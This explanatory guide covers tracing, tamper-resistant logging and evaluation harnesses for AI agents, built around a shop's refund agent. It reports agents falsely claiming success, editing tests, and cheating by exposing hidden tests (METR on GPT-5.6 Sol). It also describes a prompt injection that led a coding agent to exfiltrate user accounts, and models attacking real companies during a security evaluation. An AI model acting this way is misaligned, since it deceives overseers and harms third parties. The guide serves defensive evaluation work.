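OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides common formats and software for collecting traces, measurements and logs. Its conventions for generative AI set standard names for the fields in a span, so a team can change its trace viewer or agent framework without translating every record. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers model and tool calls, and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers agents. The table shows how the April 2026 versions treat the main items in a trace.

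| Information | Field | Saved by default |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | `gen_ai.agent.version` | Yes, if available |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Yes, if available |
| Model requested, and model that answered | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes, if available |
| Tool name and call identifier | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Yes, if available |
| Tool arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |
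| Text that the model read and wrote | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| Credential used, external effect | None in the tool-call span | No |

The two model fields are separate because a provider may answer a request for "gpt-4" with a specific version, such as "gpt-4-0613". The team has to add its own fields for the credential and the external effect.

The conventions leave content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. OpenTelemetry cites storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational and user data. However, the default removes what a reader needs to find the first wrong step. When Zhu and Pu cut their traces down to fields compatible with OpenTelemetry, the models correctly identified that step at most 0.5% of the time. They chose a conservative set of fields, so the result is weak evidence about teams that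 opt in to saving content. The shop could opt in for every action that changes something, such as a refund, and save the text separately where few people can open it.

The conventions still have "Development" status, so names can change. In version 1.37, for example, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. A dashboard that searches for the old name would miss traces that use the new one. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of 21 August. A team can already use the conventions if it saves the version number with each trace and stays on one version until it chooses to upgrade.

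### Recording at the operating system

The harness can record what the model read and requested, but it may miss what happens once a tool starts another program. If a coding agent runs a script, the trace might show only that it finished with the status "ok", even if the script deleted files or sent data to an unknown server. The operating system handles these actions, so a recorder there can capture them. But its records alone don't show which instruction led to the actions, and a legitimate script may look the same as an attack.

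*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of record. It uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the core of an operating system. One program copies the agent's messages to and from the model while the encryption library handles them as plain text. Another records the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make. AgentSight links an action to a model's reply if the agent's own process started it, if it came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, or if both contain the same file name, address or command. A second model then checks the combined record for suspicious sequences.

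In one test, a project's documentation led a coding agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, and the second model flagged it as an attack. This was a single demonstration, and Zheng and colleagues report no rates of missed attacks or false alarms.

The AgentSight paper measured the tool's overhead by running three tasks with Claude Code, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. The tasks took 0.4% to 4.9% longer with AgentSight, 2.9% on average. The 4.9% increase was 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds. A language model's response time can easily vary by that much, so three runs can show only that the overhead is probably small.

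Operating-system records also have gaps. They can show that the refund agent contacted the payment company, but not the refund itself, which happens on that company's servers. AgentSight reads encrypted traffic by attaching to common encryption libraries, so it could miss traffic from a program that uses its own encryption code. This kind of recording is probably more useful for a coding agent, which works mostly through commands and files, than for a refund agent. For refunds, the payment company's records are the better outside check.

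### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The refund agent's final message was false. An agent's account of its actions is text the model generated, and it can be wrong like any other output. The same is true of the reasoning that packages such as AgentTrace save, which may suggest why the model chose P377. Only the tool call and the refund number establish what the agent did.

The harness has to write the record in a place that the agent cannot change. AgentTrace appends its records to local files, but other programs may be able to edit those files. If the agent can run commands under the same user account, a single command can delete the log. An agent told to free up disk space might delete old logs without intending to hide anything. A safer harness sends each record straight to a separate machine, using a credential that allows it to add records but not to alter or delete them. That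 credential must stay outside the sandbox where the agent's commands run, or the agent could add false records.

A team can also make changes to the log detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes. Each entry stores a hash of its own record *r* combined with the previous entry's hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

In a hash-chained log, anyone who alters record 5 must recalculate every later hash, and the final hash will no longer match a copy kept elsewhere. The chain reveals changes to any record logged before the final hash was last copied, but not actions that were never logged. Comparing the log with an outside source can reveal those missing actions. If the payment company lists 212 refunds under the agent's credential and the log contains 209, three refunds are missing from the log. This check works only if nobody else uses the credential.

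The team must also decide what happens when logging fails. AlSayyad and colleagues designed AgentTrace so that a logging failure never stops the agent. That design is reasonable for an agent that only searches a catalogue. For refunds, the shop may prefer a harness that refuses any refund it cannot log first, even though a logging fault will then delay some customers.

### Broken links and shortened text

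If the refund agent hands part of its task to a second agent, the message must include the run identifier and the parent span's identifier. Otherwise the second agent's spans start a new trace with no link to the first. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) describe this gap in a system they built at IBM. Each agent writes its own log, so following a request from one agent to the next means joining several logs. They note that passing the trace identifiers between agents would make it possible to follow the request directly.

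Logging software often shortens long text, which can mislead a reader. If the trace kept only the first half of the order list in span 3, the reader would see order 4417 and payment P310 but not where P377 came from, and might conclude that the model had invented it. A shortened field should be marked as incomplete and stored with its original length and a hash of the full text. The recording system in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can store a preview and a hash of each model input. The hash shows whether two inputs were identical, but nobody can recover a long text from it.

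### Storage, secrets and personal data

Saving the complete input of every model call takes a lot of storage because each input repeats the history so far. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the history at the end of a 100-step run is 100,000 tokens, but the 100 saved inputs add up to about 5 million. Saving each message once, and listing which messages each call included, reduces the total to about 100,000. If the harness condenses the history during the run, it must save the condensed version too, because that is what the model received.

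Keeping a random sample of runs saves space but loses rare events. If 10 runs in 10,000 contain a harmful attempt and the team keeps 1% of traces, there is about a 90% chance that it keeps none of the ten. The team would do better to keep every run that changed something outside the harness and sample the rest. In the IBM system, an agent recommends which traces to drop and asks the user before it applies the policy. That approval matters even more if the agent might recommend dropping its own traces.

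Secrets spread through a trace like other text. If an agent opens a settings file at step 10 of a 100-step run, a password in that file can appear in the 90 model inputs that follow. The harness can mask passwords before saving anything, but filters that look for familiar patterns will miss passwords that don't match them. It is safer to keep secrets out of the model's input, which the harness can do by adding the credential after the model requests the tool call.

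Customer names, addresses and complaints also end up in traces. The shop might delete message text after 90 days but keep times, versions and refund numbers for as long as a customer can dispute a payment. Deleting text would break a chain of hashes that included the text itself, so the shop can store the text separately and put only its hash in the chain. Someone could still recover a phone number from its hash by trying every possible number, so the shop should add a random value to the text before hashing and delete that value along with the text.

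### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Providers of these systems, and organisations that use them, must keep any logs they control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The Act lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification systems.

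These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that only refunds sales tax would probably not count as high-risk.

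## Building an evaluation harness

The shop can use the saved trace of the wrong refund to rerun the one model call that chose the wrong payment. To test the agent on the whole job, the shop can turn the incident into a test task and run the agent on it many times in an evaluation harness. The harness needs tasks, an environment it can reset, a fixed version of the agent, graders and stored traces, and a team can build them in roughly that order.

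### Tasks from real work and past failures

A task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a definition of success. For the refund task, the instruction is to refund $8.40 of extra tax on order 4417. The starting state is a database of invented customers, one of whom has placed both order 4417 and order 4471. Past failures make good tasks because the team knows they can happen. The shop should also include a sample of ordinary refunds to check that the agent still handles them.

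Some tasks should require the agent to do nothing, such as a request for a refund that has already gone through. Coding agents often fail this kind of test. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, gave four models bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix. Each model edited the working code in at least 60% of its 50 runs.

Before using a task, the team should confirm that a correct solution passes and that the untouched starting state fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests used for this in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. One set fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix, so it catches regressions. The team should also ask a colleague who has not seen the grader to do the task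 from the instruction alone, and should repair the task if a sensible answer fails.

### A resettable environment and a fixed agent

Every run has to start from the same state. If one run refunds order 4417 and the next starts with the changed database, a second refund would be a mistake. A common solution is to save the starting files, programs and settings in a package called a container image, and to start a fresh copy for each run. The refund task also needs a simulated payment service that accepts and records refunds but moves no money.

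The agent must not be able to find the answers. The expected result and the grading program should stay on a separate machine until the run ends. An agent with internet access may also find answers online. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) routed the agent's web requests through a proxy that blocked known sources of the answers and logged every request. A second agent searched the logs and the trace for sources the proxy had not blocked.

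If a stand-in payment server crashes, the harness should mark the run invalid and count it separately from the agent's failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026) excluded 75 runs whose execution had failed and kept 1,794. The agent failed in 66.0% of the runs that were kept. Counting the excluded runs as failures would have raised that figure to 67.4%. An agent can also cause a crash itself, for example by filling the disk, so someone should read the trace before discarding a run.

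The agent is harder to keep constant than the environment. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 tests across nine benchmarks and nine models. They found that some providers replaced a model without changing its name, and that a change to OpenAI's interface broke several agent harnesses. If a provider offers no permanently fixed version, a team comparing two prompts can alternate between them over the same few days, so that an unannounced change affects both.

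A team can check a new evaluation harness by reproducing a known result. The Center for AI Safety did this with OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4, and found and fixed faults in the testing framework during its first large runs (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Much of the software already exists. Kapoor and colleagues have published their harness, which can run any agent that exposes one simple Python function, and METR has announced the open-source release of Hawk, its platform for large evaluations (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026).

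### Choosing a grader

| Grader | How it decides | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on final state | A program compares files and databases with the expected state | Refunds, bookings, updates to records | Misses actions that leave no change |
| Executed tests | A program runs the code that the agent wrote | Bug fixes, new features | Can reject correct code or accept incomplete code |
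| Model grader | A language model applies written criteria | Tone and accuracy of a message | Makes errors that the team has to measure |
| Human review | A person applies the same criteria | Disputed cases, labels for calibration | Slow and expensive, and reviewers disagree |

Most tasks need more than one grader. To grade a refund, a program can check the payment records, a model can judge whether the message to the customer is accurate, and a person can review a sample of their verdicts.

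The agent must not be able to change the grader. A coding agent can make a failing test pass by editing the test, so *Pairing Matters* (2026) removed edits to tests and selected configuration files from each agent's work before grading it. This filter would also discard useful new tests, so a task that asks the agent to write tests needs a different grader.

### Calibrating a model grader

To calibrate a model grader, people label a set of runs as good or bad, the model grades the same runs, and the team compares the verdicts. The percentage of matching verdicts can look high even if the grader is poor. In an example from Jarmak, two graders judge 100 runs. They pass the same 85 and fail the same 5, and each passes 5 that the other fails. They agree on 90% of runs, but because each passes 90% of runs, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% even if their verdicts were unrelated.

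Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond this chance level. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If one of these graders is a person whose labels are correct, the other passed 5 of the 10 bad runs.

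A lenient grader also makes a decline in the agent look smaller than it is. If *t* is the share of good runs that the grader passes and *f* is the share of bad runs that it passes, the team can estimate the true success rate from the score:

true success rate = (score − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is 85/90 and *f* is 5/10, so a score of 90% corresponds to a true success rate of 90%. If a new version of the agent scores 80%, its true rate is about 68%, so a 10-point drop in the score reflects a drop of about 22 points in the true rate. This correction assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on both versions, so the team should repeat the calibration after a large change to the agent, the grading model or the criteria.

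The labelled set needs enough bad runs to measure *f*. With 5 passes out of 10 bad runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. In another of Jarmak's examples, 20 of 1,000 items contain a defect. A random sample of 100 would contain about two, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Labelling 40 defective, 40 borderline and 40 routine items gives a better estimate, but the team has to weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose the grader rejects 36 of the 40 defective items and 2 of the 40 routine ones. Among the original 1,000 items, it would reject about 18 of the 20 defective items and 48 of the 950 routine ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms.

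### Grading a refund and its side effects

For the refund task, the harness copies the order database and the payment records before and after each run and lists every difference. The grader first checks that order 4417's payment, P310, has a single refund of $8.40. It then checks for side effects by comparing the differences with a list of changes the shop allows, which are this refund, a note on order 4417 and one message to the customer. Any other difference is treated as forbidden. Listing what is allowed is safer than listing what is forbidden, because nobody can think of every possible mistake. The first few runs will probably reveal harmless changes, such as updated timestamps, that the shop needs to add to the list.

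Some forbidden actions leave the final state unchanged. The agent might read every customer's address, or refund the wrong payment and cancel the refund before the run ends. The grader has to look for these actions in the trace.

| What happened in the run | Correct result | Forbidden side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded P310 | Yes | No |
| The agent refunded P377 and reported success | No | Yes, in the payment records |
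| The agent downloaded the full customer list, then refunded P310 | Yes | Yes, in the trace |
| The agent refunded P377, cancelled that refund, then refunded P310 | Yes | Yes, in the trace |
| The agent asked staff to confirm the order and refunded nothing | No | No |
| The payment server crashed | Invalid run | Invalid run |

Three of the five valid runs produced the correct result, but only one did so without a forbidden side effect. The shop should report both numbers, because a single score can hide harm, as in Harness-Bench and the web benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

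The team should test the grader before it tests the agent. For each row of the table, it can write a short script that imitates that case and confirm that the grader returns the right pair of verdicts. The script for the second row matters most because it repeats the original incident.

### Why a claim of success cannot be the grade

Neither check uses the agent's closing message. Jarmak supports this practice with a result from Mehta's study of 1,750 runs. In the 250 runs where GPT-5 worked without extra guidance, it submitted work every time but solved the task only 44% of the time. Mehta gave each of four models 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a reviewed subset of SWE-bench, and ran each task five times.

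| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs whose fix passed the tests | Tasks with five submissions and no passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

A submission ends the run as if the work were complete, though it is not quite a written claim that the bug is gone. A dashboard that ranked models by completed runs would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed at least as many bugs. Repeating the runs and looking for consistent answers would not have solved the problem, because on 19 tasks GPT-5 submitted a wrong fix all five times, and the wrong fixes for a given task were much more alike than fixes for unrelated tasks.

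The other 750 runs tested two prompts that might have prevented these failures. With one, the agent had to explain the bug before editing code, and with the other, it had to write a failing test first. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0% with the explanation and 44.0% with the test, so neither prompt made a meaningful difference.

The 44% may be too low, because some SWE-bench Verified tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of a set of tasks that its o3 model often failed. If the same share of GPT-5's rejected fixes were correct, its success rate would be about 77%, and nearly a quarter of its submissions would still be wrong.

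Agents also make explicit false claims about their work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared coding agents' final messages with hidden tests and confirmed 13 cases of an agent overstating what it had done. In one, the agent reported that its own test passed, but the code failed all three hidden tests. A first pass had flagged 15 cases, but a closer reading overturned two, including one in which the agent began its message by saying the work was not done.

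The evidence for other kinds of agent is thin. *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what*, a forum post about agents that operate web browsers, withdrew its claim that false reports of success are a general property of such agents after two new tasks produced none in ten runs. Ten runs without a false report are still compatible with a rate of about one in four. Even if false reports are rare, the shop doesn't need to rely on the agent's message, because it can look up the refund.

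### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

Tests written by professional developers can also give wrong grades. Three experts reviewed each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

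In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a documentation tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the instruction, so a working solution with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the instruction did not describe. One instruction describes one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

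OpenAI also found that every model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training. In one run, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the instruction did not, along with the software release that might have introduced it. Such knowledge helps most when the tests are unfair, so a rising score can partly reflect memorized training data.

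OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it in July 2026 and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, or so weak that incomplete work passes. Others have instructions that leave out requirements or mislead the agent. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would still have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%.

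The second audit also compared two ways of reviewing tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents then examined them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. A team that uses a model to review its own tasks should therefore look for weak tests by hand. It could break a correct solution, for instance by removing the part that handles gift cards, and check that the tests fail.

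Reproducing a published score would not have revealed any of these faults. The Center for AI Safety confirmed that its software ran SWE-bench Pro, including the broken tasks, in the same way as OpenAI's.

### Cheating and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when the tasks are sound, an agent may pass them by exploiting the harness. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a method that the task forbids, to get a better score. In some runs, the model included code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

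METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends heavily on how it scores these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if the team leaves those runs out. The effect on a time horizon can be much larger because the estimate depends on the longest tasks, where data are scarce. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so a horizon of 270 hours is far outside the range they can measure.

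Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It also notes that OpenAI had the right to review its post before publication, but that METR did not change its conclusions as a result.

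A team can avoid part of this problem by choosing its rule for scoring cheating runs before it sees the results and reporting the number of such runs alongside the score. All three of METR's estimates depend on detection, since undetected cheating counts as success under every rule. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so the instructions should state plainly which methods are off limits.

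### What traces revealed in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Evaluators can use stored traces to find problems, such as cheating, that may not show up in a score. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their traces for behaviours they described, then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand. Checking only flagged cases can reveal false alarms, but not behaviours that the model missed.

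In eight cases on a web research benchmark, agents found the answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Agents booking flights sometimes charged the wrong credit card. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these examples are more useful for deciding what to look for than for estimating how often current agents behave this way.

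Other faults were in the agent harnesses. One harness, distributed with an airline customer service benchmark, included real test examples in its prompt. Kapoor and colleagues found the leak only after paying for the runs, and had to drop the results. In the web research benchmark, the task instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the harness instructions were to write an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the harness instructions, and their explanations were graded as wrong answers.

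Across three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. Still, a team that sees a low score should read some failed traces before it tries to improve the agent. It should also read some successful ones, because *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) found that coding runs that solved their tasks still differed in how much failed work they contained.

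### Containing the harness

An evaluation can cause real damage if its environment connects to the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models under test gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these incidents in six of 141,006 stored runs, which it reviewed after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

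In the evaluations, each model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the environment. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model attacked that company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the sixth, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

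Anthropic considers the incidents more a failure of the harness and its operation than of the models' alignment. The open connection explains how the models got out, but not everything they did next. In all four runs against the first company, the model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the system was real, and continued the attack. The model in the sixth run stopped after reaching the same conclusion. The models and circumstances differed, so this is weak evidence that newer models behave better.

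The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found all three within two days of starting its review in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic could find the incidents because it had stored the traces, but for about three months nobody had searched them for this problem. Anthropic lists several measures that could have helped, including checking every route to the internet before the evaluation, watching the logs while it ran, and telling the model which systems were in scope.

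Stating the limits of a test environment in a prompt does not enforce them. Before each batch of runs, a program inside the environment should try to connect to an outside address, and the harness should not start if the connection succeeds. The team that writes the tasks and the team that runs the environment should both look at the same result. Fictional companies should have web addresses reserved for testing, so that a misdirected request reaches nobody.

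The shop's refund tests carry less risk than a cybersecurity evaluation, but they allow the same kind of mistake. If someone gives the harness the live payment credential instead of the test one, 50 runs of the refund task could send a real customer 50 refunds. The harness can guard against this by checking the credential's mode with the payment service and stopping unless it is "test".

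## Deciding from test results whether to release

Suppose the online shop has written a new prompt for its refund agent and run the new and current versions on the same 100 test tasks. The new version passes 82 and the current one passes 74. Most failures are harmless because the agent hands the refund request to staff. Before releasing the new version, the shop needs to know how much these totals would change in another round of testing, and whether any failure was worse than a handover.

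Scores can change a lot between rounds. Jarmak once compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks and found a lead of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, all of it due to one task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the gap on that task had disappeared. She also cites *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of 60,000 runs on coding tasks. The success rate from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, as large as many of the improvements developers report.

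### Success in one of *k* tries and in all *k*

Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight runs is 94%, and the chance of eight successes is less than 0.01%.

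Pass@*k* suits work where a reliable check can pick out a good result and the bad ones do no harm. For example, a coding agent could write eight fixes in separate sandboxes, and the developer could keep one that passes the tests. Pass^*k* suits work that takes effect without anyone choosing among the results, such as issuing refunds. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^*k* for this kind of task.

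A team can estimate both from more than *k* runs. If a task succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, then:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimated chance of three successes in three runs is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but this shortcut overestimates on average. The team then averages the estimates over all tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that both formulas assume no run leaves anything behind that could change a later one.

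Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^*k*. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task passes all eight runs on 43% of tasks. An agent that always passes 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 10 passes all eight runs on 90%, and the shop could send those ten kinds of refund to staff. Real agents fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) quotes a τ-bench result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs on retail tasks and in all eight runs on 25% of tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%.

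The gap also appears in newer models. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash made three attempts at each of 48 data-analysis tasks in one group. It succeeded at least once on 54% of them and all three times on 31%. On the 11 tasks that make up the difference, a single run could have shown either success or failure.

The shop needs the single-run success rate, not pass^*k*, to predict how many customers the agent will serve correctly and plan for the resulting workload. Each customer gets one run, so an agent with a 90% success rate fails one customer in ten whether its failures are scattered or concentrated. The shop needs pass^*k* to judge whether it can predict which refunds will fail.

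### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

The totals of 82 and 74 do not show how often the two versions disagreed. Suppose both pass 70 tasks, both fail 14, the new version alone passes 12, and the current version alone passes 4.

Only the 16 disagreements help to show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is:

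*p* = 2 × [C(16, 12) + C(16, 13) + C(16, 14) + C(16, 15) + C(16, 16)] / 2^16 ≈ 0.08

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. By the usual 5% standard, the 8-point gain is not statistically significant. The 0.08 is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the two versions were equally good, not the chance that the new version is no better.

Ignoring the pairing would waste information. If the two totals came from different sets of 100 tasks, a standard test would give a *p* of about 0.17, because one set might have been easier. The choice of test also matters with so few disagreements. A common approximation to McNemar's test gives 0.046 for the same data, just under the 5% threshold, so the shop should choose its test before seeing the results.

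An interval is more useful than *p* for a release decision. If the shop treats the number of disagreements as fixed, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 13.7. The shop can't yet claim that the new prompt is better, but it can rule out a loss of more than about one point. That would be enough to justify releasing the new prompt if the shop wanted it for another reason, such as lower cost.

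A new version may be worse than the current one even if the test finds no significant regression. Suppose a version with a different prompt passes 3 tasks that the current version fails, but fails 9 that the current version passes. Its success rate is 6 points lower, but *p* is 0.15, so a rule that blocks only significant regressions would let it through. The interval for the change runs from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 1.7. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, warn that a non-significant result alone does not make a version acceptable. They also hold back a version if the intervals or hands-on testing suggest a possible regression.

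### Repeated runs and related tasks

If the shop runs each of its 100 tasks five times, it has 500 results for each version, but they are worth fewer than 500 independent ones. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the number of results has to be divided by:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task, the divisor is 3.4, so the 500 results carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. Treating all 500 as independent would make the intervals far too narrow. A simple remedy, which Jarmak used for her five tasks, is to average each task's runs and then compare the 100 pairs of averages.

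Tasks can also be related. If the shop's 100 tasks are five variations of each of 20 past refunds, an agent that misreads one variation will probably misread the others. The independent units are then the 20 refunds. The shop can calculate an interval with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 20 refunds at random with replacement, includes all five variations of each, and recalculates the difference.

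Running each task more times reduces the noise from the agent's own variation, but only adding tasks reduces the uncertainty about refunds that the test doesn't include. If the budget is tight, a sample of tasks may be enough for routine checks. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 past test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A method that chose each question based on earlier answers estimated the full score to within 1.03 points on average, using 200 questions, or 38.5% of a full run. The deployed system was simpler and used fixed sets of questions balanced by difficulty. However, a smaller set is more likely to miss a rare harmful action.

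### No harmful action in 300 runs

An agent can pass a test without taking a harmful action even if its rate of harm is too high. An agent that takes a harmful action in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). After 300 runs without a harmful action, the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 1%, or 100 harmful actions in 10,000 runs. For *n* such runs, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a harmful action.

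The same calculation applies to any count of zero. Gong and colleagues asked users of a new model whether its suggestions had become worse, and none of the 25 who replied said yes. They calculated that the true share could still be as high as 11.3%.

If the 300 runs are 30 tasks run ten times each, the upper limit could be much higher. In the worst case, whether the agent does harm depends entirely on the task, so the test amounts to 30 observations and the upper limit is 9.5%. Either limit applies only to live refunds that resemble the test tasks.

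A zero-tolerance rule has the same limits. If the agent attempted a harmful action in 1% of runs, 10,000 runs would cause about 2.8 permanent losses with the supports in the earlier calculation, and 100 without them. Even after a clean test, the shop would need access limits and a way to undo mistakes.

### Measuring consistency and performance under stress

An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent behaves when conditions change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this separately for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others that contained errors. Each model ran every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of tools and data, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

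Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. They measure consistency of outcomes by taking the share *p* of successful runs on each task and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes in half its runs scores 0. An agent that fails everything would get a perfect score, so the metric is useful only alongside the success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. They measure robustness by dividing the success rate under changed conditions by the normal one.

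Success rates rose substantially over two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Consistency remained low for all the models. Most handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models were better at predicting their own success and broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide rare but severe harm.

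These findings come from two benchmarks, each run with one agent harness, and a language model judged the safety violations. They still support testing the refund agent with several wordings of each request, since customers will not use the shop's wording.

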